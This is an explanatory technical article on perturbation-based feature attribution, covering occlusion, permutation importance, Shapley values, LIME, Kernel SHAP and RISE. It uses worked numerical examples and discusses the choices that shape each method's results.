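# Perturbation and Occlusion as Measures of Feature Importance

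## Measuring importance by changing the input

Perturbation measures of feature importance test which parts of an input a model's output depended on. The analyst changes or hides one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The larger the change, the higher that part ranks. Most of these measures require only running the model repeatedly, not access to its internals, so people apply them to image classifiers, credit-scoring formulas and language models.

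A *model* here is any fixed rule, usually learned from data, that turns an input into an output. A *feature* is one unit of input that the analyst can change separately, such as a pixel, a patch of an image, a column of a table, or a word. The *output score* is the single number whose change the analyst records, such as the probability a classifier gives to "dog". An *attribution* is a number meant to measure how much a feature mattered to one prediction. The *replacement value*, which many papers call the baseline or the reference, is what the analyst puts in place of the original feature.

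Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants for their risk of default. The model starts at 10 points, adds 20 for each missed payment up to a maximum of three, and adds half a point for each per cent of income spent on existing debts. An applicant with five missed payments and a debt share of 40% scores 10 + 60 + 20 = 90. We can measure how much the score depends on each input by setting that input to zero and seeing how far the score falls. Setting missed payments to zero lowers the score by 60, and setting the debt share to zero lowers it by 20, so missed payments matter more by this measure.

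### Three meanings of importance

The order reverses if importance is measured by the effect of a tiny change. One missed payment more or less makes no difference to this applicant, who is well past the cap, while one percentage point of debt still changes the score by half a point. The gradient measures this effect as the rate at which the output score changes for a very small change in each feature, so missed payments have no importance by this measure.

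The attributions of 60 and 20 instead measure what each feature's presence contributed to this one prediction. The bank may also want to know how much the model relies on a feature across all its applicants. Suppose one applicant in a hundred has ever missed a payment, and the scores are exactly right. If the bank shuffles the missed-payments column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's record, at most two rows in a hundred change, by at most 60 points each, and the average error rises by at most 1.2 points. If two applicants picked at random differ by 20 percentage points of debt on average, shuffling the debt column raises the average error by 10 points, so debt again ranks first. This shuffling procedure is called permutation importance.

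All three answers are correct, even though they disagree. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down wants the second. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for the missed-payments data wants the third. Researchers call an explanation of one prediction *local* and an explanation of behaviour over a whole dataset *global*, but these labels don't distinguish the first two questions, which are both local.

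Statisticians found a similar split in linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum. Grömping distinguishes "level importance", a variable's coefficient multiplied by its mean, from importance as a share of the outcome's variance. A variable with a large coefficient that hardly varies from case to case has high level importance but accounts for almost none of the variance. She notes that even the variance shares have a simple and unique answer only when the input variables are uncorrelated, and in observational data these variables are typically correlated.

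### One factor at a time

Engineers and scientists were perturbing the inputs of their simulations long before anyone did this to an image classifier. They did so as part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, suggest that the field began in 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for non-linear relations. They trace it through Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s to the factorial designs of the 1950s. In a factorial design, the experimenter varies several factors, each at several levels, to measure both their individual effects and the effects that appear only in combination.

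A cruder method is common in practice. In one-factor-at-a-time analysis, the modeller moves one input while holding the others at nominal values, then puts it back and moves the next. Tarantola and Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, call this the most popular practice in the literature but, as the title suggests, do not approve of it. Saltelli (2016) states that with ten factors, moving one at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. This figure comes from treating the combinations as a cube with one dimension per factor and the nominal values at its centre. Every point the modeller reaches by moving a single factor lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. In two dimensions that ball is a disc that fills 79% of the square, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25% of the cube.

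The figure matters less when explaining a single prediction, because that doesn't require surveying the whole cube. But changing one input at a time still misses any effect that appears only when two inputs change together.

Mozer and Smolensky next applied the idea to small neural networks in the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, they wanted to trim units that did no useful work. They defined the relevance of a unit, whether an input or an internal ("hidden") one, as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. One of their tests shows why perturbing a model can be more informative than reading its parameters. The network had four inputs. The first determined the right answer by itself, while the second and third merely correlated with it, at 0.6 and 0.2. After training, the connection weights followed the same pattern as the correlations: 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and roughly zero.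 The weights suggested that the second input mattered a good deal, but removal gave a relevance of 5.36 for the first input and almost zero for the other three.

The ecologists Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996), in *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, trained a network with eight inputs to predict the density of trout in 232 stretches of Pyrenean stream. To measure the effect of each input, they varied it through twelve evenly spaced values, from the lowest in the data to the highest, and held the other seven constant. The results depended on the level at which the seven were held, so they repeated the procedure with all seven at their minimum, then at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum, and took the median of the five responses. By this measure, elevation was the major influence and depth the weakest.

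They also wondered whether the network's answers were valid for combinations of conditions that were not in the training data. They had reason to, because one of the eight inputs was the Froude number, which is the water's mean speed divided by the square root of depth times gravity. It can hardly vary across its whole range while the depth and the speeds at the surface and the bed stay fixed, so some of the streams on which they ran the network could not exist.

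In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven such techniques in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using a network that predicted the density of trout nests. They preferred partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results, and found that perturbing the inputs ranked them well but lacked stability. However, nobody knows the true ranking for trout nests. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared methods on simulated data, where the true ranking can be set in advance. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered patches of photographs to see which ones an image classifier needed, about 25 years after the basic idea appeared in neural networks.

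### Why removal is usually a fiction

Mozer and Smolensky wrote of the error "without" a unit, but they kept the unit and multiplied its activity by zero. The inputs in their simulations were −1 or 1, so "removing" an input had the same effect as setting it to 0, a value that no training pattern contained.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so the difficulty is general. An image network needs a number for every pixel, and the loan formula needs one for the debt share. The analyst has to supply a replacement value, and the attribution depends on which value she chooses. Replacing the applicant's debt share with zero gave it an attribution of 20. If the average applicant has a debt share of 30% and the analyst uses that instead, the attribution drops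 to 5. With a replacement of 50% it becomes −5, and the same debt now appears to have helped the applicant. Each attribution is a comparison with some other applicant, and it means little unless one knows which.

One way to remove a feature is to train a new model without it, but the new model may rely more on whatever correlates with that feature, and it is not the model that made the prediction. If the analyst controls the training, she can instead train a model from the start to recognise blanks as missing values. Removal is easier with text, because a language model accepts prompts of many lengths and the analyst can delete a sentence outright. The resulting change in the output score is called the leave-one-out effect. However, the shortened prompt may read quite differently from the original.

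### Three choices that define a method

In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the fuller version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe 26 existing methods as combinations of three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects for each feature. Any option for one choice can go with any option for the others, which let them build and compare more than 60 new combinations.

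For occlusion and permutation importance the last choice is the same. Write D for the full set of features and u(S) for the measured behaviour when only the features in S are present. The attribution of feature i is then

a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i).

In occlusion, u is the output score for one input, and a fixed value such as zero replaces the missing feature. In permutation importance, u is the negative of the model's average error over a dataset, so that useful features get positive numbers, and the replacement values come from other rows of the data. The table lists both alongside three related methods, following the classification by Covert and colleagues.

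| Method | What stands in for the removed feature | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Prediction for one input | Remove one feature at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | Values plausible given the other features | Prediction for one input | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation importance | Values from other rows | Average error over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
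| Feature ablation | Nothing: the analyst trains a new model without it | Average error over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other rows | Prediction for one input | Shapley value: average effect over all orders of adding features |

Most disagreements about perturbation measures concern the first column of choices, which covers what should replace a missing feature. The options include black squares, average colours and realistic fillings. The worry about streams that cannot exist also belongs here. Covert and colleagues set the formal condition that once a feature is removed, its original value must have no effect on the result. Blurring part of a photograph fails this condition because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible.

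The choice of which behaviour to measure can reverse a ranking. Mozer and Smolensky had a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. When they measured error as the plain difference between output and target, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the figures were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher. They had estimated relevance with a derivative to save computing time, and the derivative of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the error does. The network learned the exception last, so that case still had the largest error and dominated the sum.

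Gradients mostly fall outside this scheme, since an infinitesimal change removes nothing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include them through a list of five choices, one of which is the path from a reference input to the actual input along which some methods add up gradients. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". That seems right, though it leaves open whether some assumptions are better than others for a given purpose. For removal, Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over values plausible given the remaining features is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

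The choice of summary depends largely on how much computation the analyst can do. Occlusion and permutation importance remove one feature at a time, which requires only one altered version of the input per feature. Measuring every combination of present and absent features requires 2^d versions for d features, or over a million for a table with twenty columns, so methods that use all the combinations have to approximate.

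## Occluding one part of the input at a time

A loan form has few features, so altering them one at a time takes little compute, but even a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 altered inputs. Hiding a single pixel also tends to change the output very little, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Analysts therefore usually slide a patch across the image, covering all the pixels beneath it.

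### The sliding patch

The procedure goes by the name of occlusion, or occlusion sensitivity, and has six steps.

1. Run the model on the original image x and note the output score f(x), such as the probability of "dog".
2. Cover a patch in the top left corner with a replacement value, often flat grey or black (the colour matters in its own right), and leave all the other pixels alone.
3. Run the model on the altered image and store the difference f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced).
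4. Restore the original pixels, move the patch along by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until every part of the image has had its turn.
5. Give each pixel the average of the differences from all the patches that covered it.
6. Draw these averages as colours over the image.

A positive number means that covering the area lowered the score, so its contents supported the class, while a negative number means that covering it raised the score. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* calls these negative regions distractor areas. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the cat will often be negative on the map for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (2016), which shows occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat", suggests that regions where the score rises may contain other, confusing classes.

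The averaging in step 5 blurs the map. Take a row of five pixels, a patch two pixels wide and a stride of one. Suppose that only the third pixel affects the output, and that losing it lowers the score by 0.6. The four patches give differences of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the averages for the five pixels are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The second and fourth pixels each get half the third pixel's value, although neither affects the output. So a halo around an object on an occlusion map may come from the patch rather than the model.

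*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes a version of occlusion that records the proportional fall in the score, 1 − f(altered x)/f(x), sums the results for each pixel and divides the finished map by its total. Dividing by f(x) doesn't affect the ranking of pixels within one image, as long as the score is a probability. Summing the results, where other implementations average them, can change the ranking because patches cover the middle of an image more often than its corners. With a patch 16 pixels wide and a stride of 8, four patches cover each interior pixel but only one covers a corner pixel.

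### Object or background

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) first used the method on image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a network to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand categories, and wanted to know whether its labels depended on the object or on the surroundings.

They slid a grey square over test photographs and tracked three quantities: the total activity of one feature map, the probability of the correct class, and the class the network ranked as most probable. A feature map is a grid of units inside the network that all respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They chose the map in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

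One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top class was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, while the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. The output draws on many feature maps at once, so the most active one is a poor guide to which parts of the image affect the prediction.

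Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects within the scene, because the probability of the correct class fell significantly when the square covered the object. I think their examples, from only three photographs, support just part of this conclusion. They show that the network relied on the object, but they are much weaker evidence that it made no use of the background. A square over a dog's face hides most of what identifies the dog, whereas a square over a lawn leaves plenty of grass visible, so the probability might not fall at any background position even if the network relied partly on grass.

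In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus also measured how occlusion changes the network's internal values, rather than its output score. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether these values moved in the same directions each time. In the fifth layer, their measure of inconsistency was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed patches. In the seventh layer, the difference almost disappeared.

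### The cost of a map

A patch w pixels wide, moved across an image n pixels wide with a stride of s pixels, takes (n − w)/s + 1 positions in each row, with the fraction rounded up if necessary. A 16×16 patch with a stride of 8 on a 224×224 image takes 208/8 + 1 = 27 positions across and 27 down, which gives 729 altered images. Covering every pixel separately requires 50,176 altered images.

The stride affects this number far more than the patch size does. Halving the stride to 4 raises the count to 53 × 53 = 2,809, and a stride of 1 raises it to 43,681, which saves little compared with occluding one pixel at a time.

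*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports the speed of several methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the period. Occlusion with 32×32 patches and a stride of 16, which requires 169 altered images per map, produced 2.4 maps a second. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, produced 204 a second. At the measured occlusion speed, the map with 729 altered images would take about two seconds and the single-pixel map about two minutes. Newer hardware shortens these times, but the ratio between them stays the same.

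In return, as Samek and colleagues point out, occlusion can explain even a model that the analyst can reach only through an online service.

### Patch size, stride and shape

If the patch is too small, an object can vanish from the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, pasted a tennis ball onto a black background of 224×224 pixels and ran occlusion with patches of five sizes. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. Each patch left enough of the ball visible that the classifier's confidence did not change, so no part of the ball appeared to matter. But when the ball was 19 pixels across, the highlighted region was a square that grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball.

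An analyst with an unfamiliar photograph doesn't know in advance how large the relevant part is. It could be an object, or a texture spread over half the picture. PyTorch's tutorial advises using a patch big enough to change the object's appearance, which is sensible but assumes the analyst has already decided what the object is.

Bansal and colleagues also compared maps made with patch sizes from 5 to 53 pixels on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The maps were highly sensitive to patch size, more so than maps from the two other methods were to the settings varied in the same way. Changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 hardly altered how the maps looked, but it changed the error in locating the main object by about 10% of its average on two of the four classifiers.

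Other papers treat patch size as less of a concern. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), on models that analyse faces, reports that larger patches made the map fuzzier but did not change its general pattern, and chooses 15×15 as a balance between detail and computing time. Perhaps faces are an easy case, because they take up about the same share of every picture and their parts have familiar sizes. *Grad-CAM* tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels on an image of a tiger cat and found 35×35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth. That is a judgement about how the map looks, and a map can look good while missing what the model used.

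The stride should be no larger than the patch, or some pixels never get covered. A smaller stride makes the map smoother, but the patch size still limits how much detail the map can show.

The shape of the patch can vary with the input. In a colour image, it normally replaces all three colour values of a pixel together, which makes it a block. For recordings over time, a strip makes more sense. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains a model that detects depression from electrical activity at the scalp, and covers 50 consecutive samples of one channel at a time, moving on by 25. As with the tennis ball, a long strip does not show where within it the relevant signal lies, and a short one may barely disturb a pattern that is spread out in time. The paper then ranks the channels by the average absolute size of their effects. This discards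 the sign of each effect, so a channel that counts against a diagnosis of depression can rank as high as one that counts in favour.

### Which output score to record

So far the score has been a probability. A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The analyst can record the change in either the logit or the probability, and this choice can reverse the importance ranking of the input parts.

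Suppose there are two classes, with logits of 4 for the target and 2 for its rival.

| Image | Target logit | Rival logit | Target probability | Fall in logit | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | | |
| Patch A hidden | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch B hidden | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |

A matters twice as much as B if we measure importance by the logit, but if we measure it by the probability, B matters a good deal and A does not matter at all. For example, if the classes are "dog" and "cat", A might be a patch of fur, which supports both equally, and B might be the muzzle, which supports "dog" and counts against "cat".

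The main argument for measuring changes in logits rather than probabilities is that probabilities flatten out near 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this problem for its own method with a logit that is the sum of two inputs. The problem is worse for occlusion. If both inputs are 100, hiding either one lowers the logit from 200 to 100 but leaves the probability indistinguishable from 1, so measuring only the probability makes both inputs appear irrelevant.

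Something similar may have contributed to the blank maps of the tennis ball. Bansal and colleagues recorded probabilities and report one of 0.998 for the ball. A patch that cut the odds tenfold would still have left a probability of 0.98, and such a small drop would hardly show on a map.

The argument against using logits is that their absolute level means nothing, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A fixed amount cancels when the score after occlusion is subtracted from the score before it, but the amount can vary with the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering a network in this way can change its attributions without changing its predictions.

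*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) warns that much of the change in a word's logit in a language model may be a shift shared by the whole vocabulary, and that the logit can even move in the opposite direction to the word's probability. When tracing a prediction back through the model, the paper therefore starts from the target word's logit minus the average of all the logits, or minus a rival word's logit where there is a natural rival.

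These two corrections can disagree. In the table, subtracting the average of the two logits gives a fall of 0 for A and 1 for B, which matches the ranking by probability. With 998 more classes whose logits don't change, removing A barely moves the average, so the corrected logit falls by 1.996 for A and still by 1 for B, and A ranks first again. The gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits ranks B first in both cases and also avoids the flattening, but the analyst has to choose the rival class.

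The choice of score depends on the question. The gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits is the natural choice for finding out why the model chose "dog" over "cat". The "dog" logit alone comes closer to measuring what in the picture looks like a dog, regardless of what else it may look like, but shifts shared across the logits can distort it. The documentation for Xplique, a software library for explaining models, makes a similar distinction between using the logit to explain the class and using the softmax probability to explain why that class is more likely than the others.

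*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this matters in practice, though it used integrated gradients rather than occlusion. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. The paper used them to rank the words and word fragments in 120 question prompts. Rankings by logit and by probability had a correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation between rankings by probability and by the logarithm of the probability was lower, at 0.47.

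That last disagreement can't arise when occlusion ranks separate patches by how far the score falls. Every patch starts from the same original score, and a probability and its logarithm rise and fall together, so both rank the patches in the same order. They can still rank pixels differently when the drops are averaged over overlapping patches. Logits and probabilities can rank even separate patches differently, as A and B show.

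Papers often don't make clear which score they used, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out. In its tests, no single score was best for every method. Methods that build their maps from a network's internal activations tended to do better with probabilities, while those that add up gradients along a path did better with logits.

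### What the software does by default

Many published maps are made with a software library, and an analyst who keeps the default settings adopts the developers' choices. Current libraries with an occlusion function include Captum (for PyTorch), Xplique, and Interpreto (for language models).

| Library | Patch and stride | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | User must give the patch size; stride 1 | Whatever the supplied model returns |
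| Xplique | 3×3 patch, stride 3 | Whatever the supplied model returns for the class |
| Interpreto | One word | Logit |

Captum averages overlapping patches as in step 5, and lets the last patch in a row extend past the edge if the stride doesn't divide the row evenly. Its default stride of 1 requires the most runs, 43,681 with a 16×16 patch, and by default the library processes them one at a time.

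Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* warns that small patches are slow and that very large ones may be inaccurate. Yet its default patch is only 3×3 pixels, which takes over 5,000 runs on a 224×224 image. Judging by the tennis ball, patches this small may well also give a faint map for a large object. The example on the same page uses 10×10 patches.

The page defines occlusion using the logit, but the code uses the model's output for the class. If the model ends in a softmax layer, the user gets a map of probabilities unless she first removes that layer, as Xplique recommends. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses logits by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits, but it also offers probabilities and log-probabilities.

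Readers can easily lose track of which score an occlusion map measures, even in a worked example. Captum's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models* takes a photograph from a file named "swan" and reports that the network predicts "goose" with a probability of 0.457. It then runs occlusion with a 15×15 patch and a stride of 8, and finds that the upper part of the bird, especially the beak, is most critical to the prediction. But the tutorial applies softmax only to print the probability and runs occlusion on the network without it, so the map shows changes in the "goose" logit. The beak could be raising the logits of several water birds together, as patch A did, so we can't tell from the map whether it made "goose" any more likely than the rest.

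## Removing several features together

Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it never measures the effect of removing two distant parts of the image together. If the parts contribute separately, that effect is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the loan formula, the two single removals lowered the score by 60 and 20, and removing both inputs lowers it by 80. But few models are plain sums, and in other models the effects of the single removals can add up to much less or much more than the effect of the joint removal.

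Two small functions show how. Each has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a replacement value of 0. The first function returns the larger input, max(x1, x2). Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Occluding one input at a time would therefore give both an attribution of zero. A similar problem arose with the large tennis ball, since every small patch left enough of the ball visible.

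The second function returns the product x1·x2. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets an attribution of 1. These attributions add up to 2, although removing both inputs together lowers the output by only 1.

### The Shapley value

One remedy is to start with every feature missing, add them back one at a time, and average each feature's effect over all the orders in which this could happen. Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. As before, u(S) is the measured behaviour when only the features in S are present, and d is the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

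φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in two orders, and the Shapley value gives each order a weight of one half. For the maximum, x1 raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. For the product, x1 adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is also ½. The values for x2 are the same. The table also includes a third function, the average of the two inputs.

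| Function | Fall when x1 goes | Fall when x2 goes | Fall when both go | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| x1·x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values add up to the total change in every row, and features that can stand in for each other no longer get zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the output with all features removed. A feature that was already absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score must not fall. The result takes u as given, so it doesn't help the analyst choose a replacement value.

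The last column of the table also shows that a Shapley value of ½ for x1 doesn't determine whether removing x1 alone would lower the output by 0, ½ or 1. No other pair of additive scores would solve this. For the maximum, each score would have to be 0 to predict the effect of removing one feature, but the two scores would have to sum to 1 to predict the effect of removing both. This is a small case of a general limit on additive scores.

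In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom added contributes 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. Curing her fever would raise the score by 3, as occlusion would show, although the Shapley value might suggest that the score would fall by 1.

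Lundberg and Lee used this example to argue for Shapley values. They asked people recruited online to divide credit for the score between the symptoms, and to divide credit between three men in a story who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. But the participants were asked to divide credit, which is what Shapley values are designed to do, so this agreement is little evidence that the values help anyone predict what the model will do next.

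Running the model on all 2^d sets of features is rarely possible. An image cut into 49 regions would take more than 560 trillion runs. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), an early application of the idea to single predictions, therefore estimated the average from a sample.

### LIME: a linear model fitted to random removals

Three widely used methods hide random combinations of features and differ mainly in how they use the resulting outputs. Each uses a *mask* to record which parts of the input remain visible.

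| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Image regions or words, each on or off | Linear fit in which masks near the original count most | Weights for a few regions or words | 5,000 in the original paper's timing example |
| Kernel SHAP | Features, each on or off | Linear fit with Shapley weights | Approximate Shapley value per feature | 2^d if exact; 50,000 in a test on images of digits |
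| RISE | An image and random soft-edged masks | Average of the masks, weighted by output score | One number per pixel | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For a photograph, LIME works as follows.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
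2. Choose at random how many superpixels to keep and which ones, and turn the rest grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the output score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, giving each altered image the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a surrogate model, a constant plus one coefficient for each visible superpixel, that matches the recorded scores as closely as possible under those weights. At most K superpixels may have a coefficient other than zero.

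The coefficients are the explanation, and the limit K keeps it short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for their example photograph. Explaining one prediction took them around ten minutes for an image network and under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees.

For text, the method switches words on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words with large coefficients in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed that the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

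"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. Switching superpixels on and off can't explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. There may also be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly non-linear near the input being explained.

The two small functions illustrate the second limit. If all four masks get equal weight, the surrogate's coefficients are ½ and ½ for both the maximum and the product. With both inputs present, it predicts 1.25 for the maximum and 0.75 for the product, but the true output is 1 in each case. If σ is so small that the mask hiding both inputs gets almost no weight, the coefficients approach 0 and 0 for the maximum and 1 and 1 for the product, which are the occlusion results. The choice of σ therefore partly determines what LIME measures.

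The result also depends on the random draw. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting the surrogate introduces its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

### Kernel SHAP: the same fit with other weights

Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers every mask and uses the right weights, with no limit on the number of coefficients. A mask that leaves s of the d features visible gets the weight

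(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. With four features, a mask with one or three visible has a weight of ¼, and a mask with two visible has a weight of ⅛. For the untouched input and the fully hidden one the formula divides by zero. This infinite weight forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends, which LIME's surrogate failed to do above. In practice a large constant such as a million does the job, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values.

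Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so an input with nearly everything hidden counts as much as one with nearly everything visible. LIME gives the mostly hidden input very little weight. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size, and found that LIME's coefficients could differ significantly from the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that regressions with different weights have different, often recognisable, solutions, and that the Shapley value is one of them.

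With many features, there are too many masks to run them all, so Kernel SHAP samples them. The software that *shapr* describes draws masks with probabilities proportional to their Shapley weights and always includes the masks that remove all features or none. Every run helps estimate every feature's value, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) identifies as the method's particular advantage. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, the older approach of sampling separately for each feature needed more runs to reach similar accuracy. Averaging over several replacement values also increases the number of runs, because each mask needs one run per replacement.

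### RISE: averaging the masks themselves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with the surrogate. RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, starts with a 7×7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells so that the edges are soft, and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset. Multiplying the photograph by this mask dims some areas to black and others only partly. After N such masks, the importance of a pixel p is

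(1 / (N × average mask value)) × Σ [ output score under the mask × value of the mask at p ].

A pixel's importance is the average output score over the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. The method uses a coarse grid because switching all 50,176 pixels independently would create far too many possible masks to sample, and because scattered black pixels can distort the model's score for reasons unrelated to the picture.

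One example is a photograph of sheep in which the network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

A RISE map needs more careful reading than an occlusion map because zero no longer means "no effect". A pixel that has no effect on the score gets the average score over all masks. If the score is a probability, a pixel that counts against the class gets a lower but still positive value. For the maximum, each input gets 1, and a third input with no effect would get ¾. For the product, these values are ½ and ¼. The difference is ¼ in both cases, so once the value for an input with no effect is subtracted, RISE can't distinguish the maximum from the product either.

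Petsiuk and colleagues tested their method, RISE, by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the predicted probability fell. On the ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and a sliding 64×64 patch 0.142, where lower is better. They attributed LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels. But RISE used 8,000 model runs, while LIME used 1,000 and the sliding patch, with a stride of 8, used 441. The comparison therefore can't show whether RISE did better because of its method or because it used more runs.

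### Which component accounts for the gains

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the components of the RISE procedure separately. They tested over 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three older image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using close to a billion model runs. To grade a map, they hid the image in steps, first from the least important pixel to the most important and then in reverse, and took the difference between the two average scores, where higher is better. The table gives some of their averages, all of which use RISE's formula except those in the last row.

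| Component | Change | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mask sampling | One region at a time → 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 13.3 → 25.6 |
| Segmentation | Square grid → superpixels | 15.8 → 18.0 |
| Scoring | Per region → per pixel, on the grid | 15.8 → 17.8 |
| Type of smoothing | Bilinear → Gaussian, on the grid | 15.9 → 15.8 |
| Formula | Lowest → highest of four, with the most random masks | 24.0 → 25.8 |

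Mask sampling made by far the largest difference. Part of the gain came from hiding regions together, since 50 random masks scored 16.0, against 13.3 for hiding one region at a time with the same amount of computation. Most of the gain came from using more masks, with 400 scoring 22.9. The two gains are linked because an image with 49 regions allows only 49 single removals, so using more masks requires hiding regions in combination.

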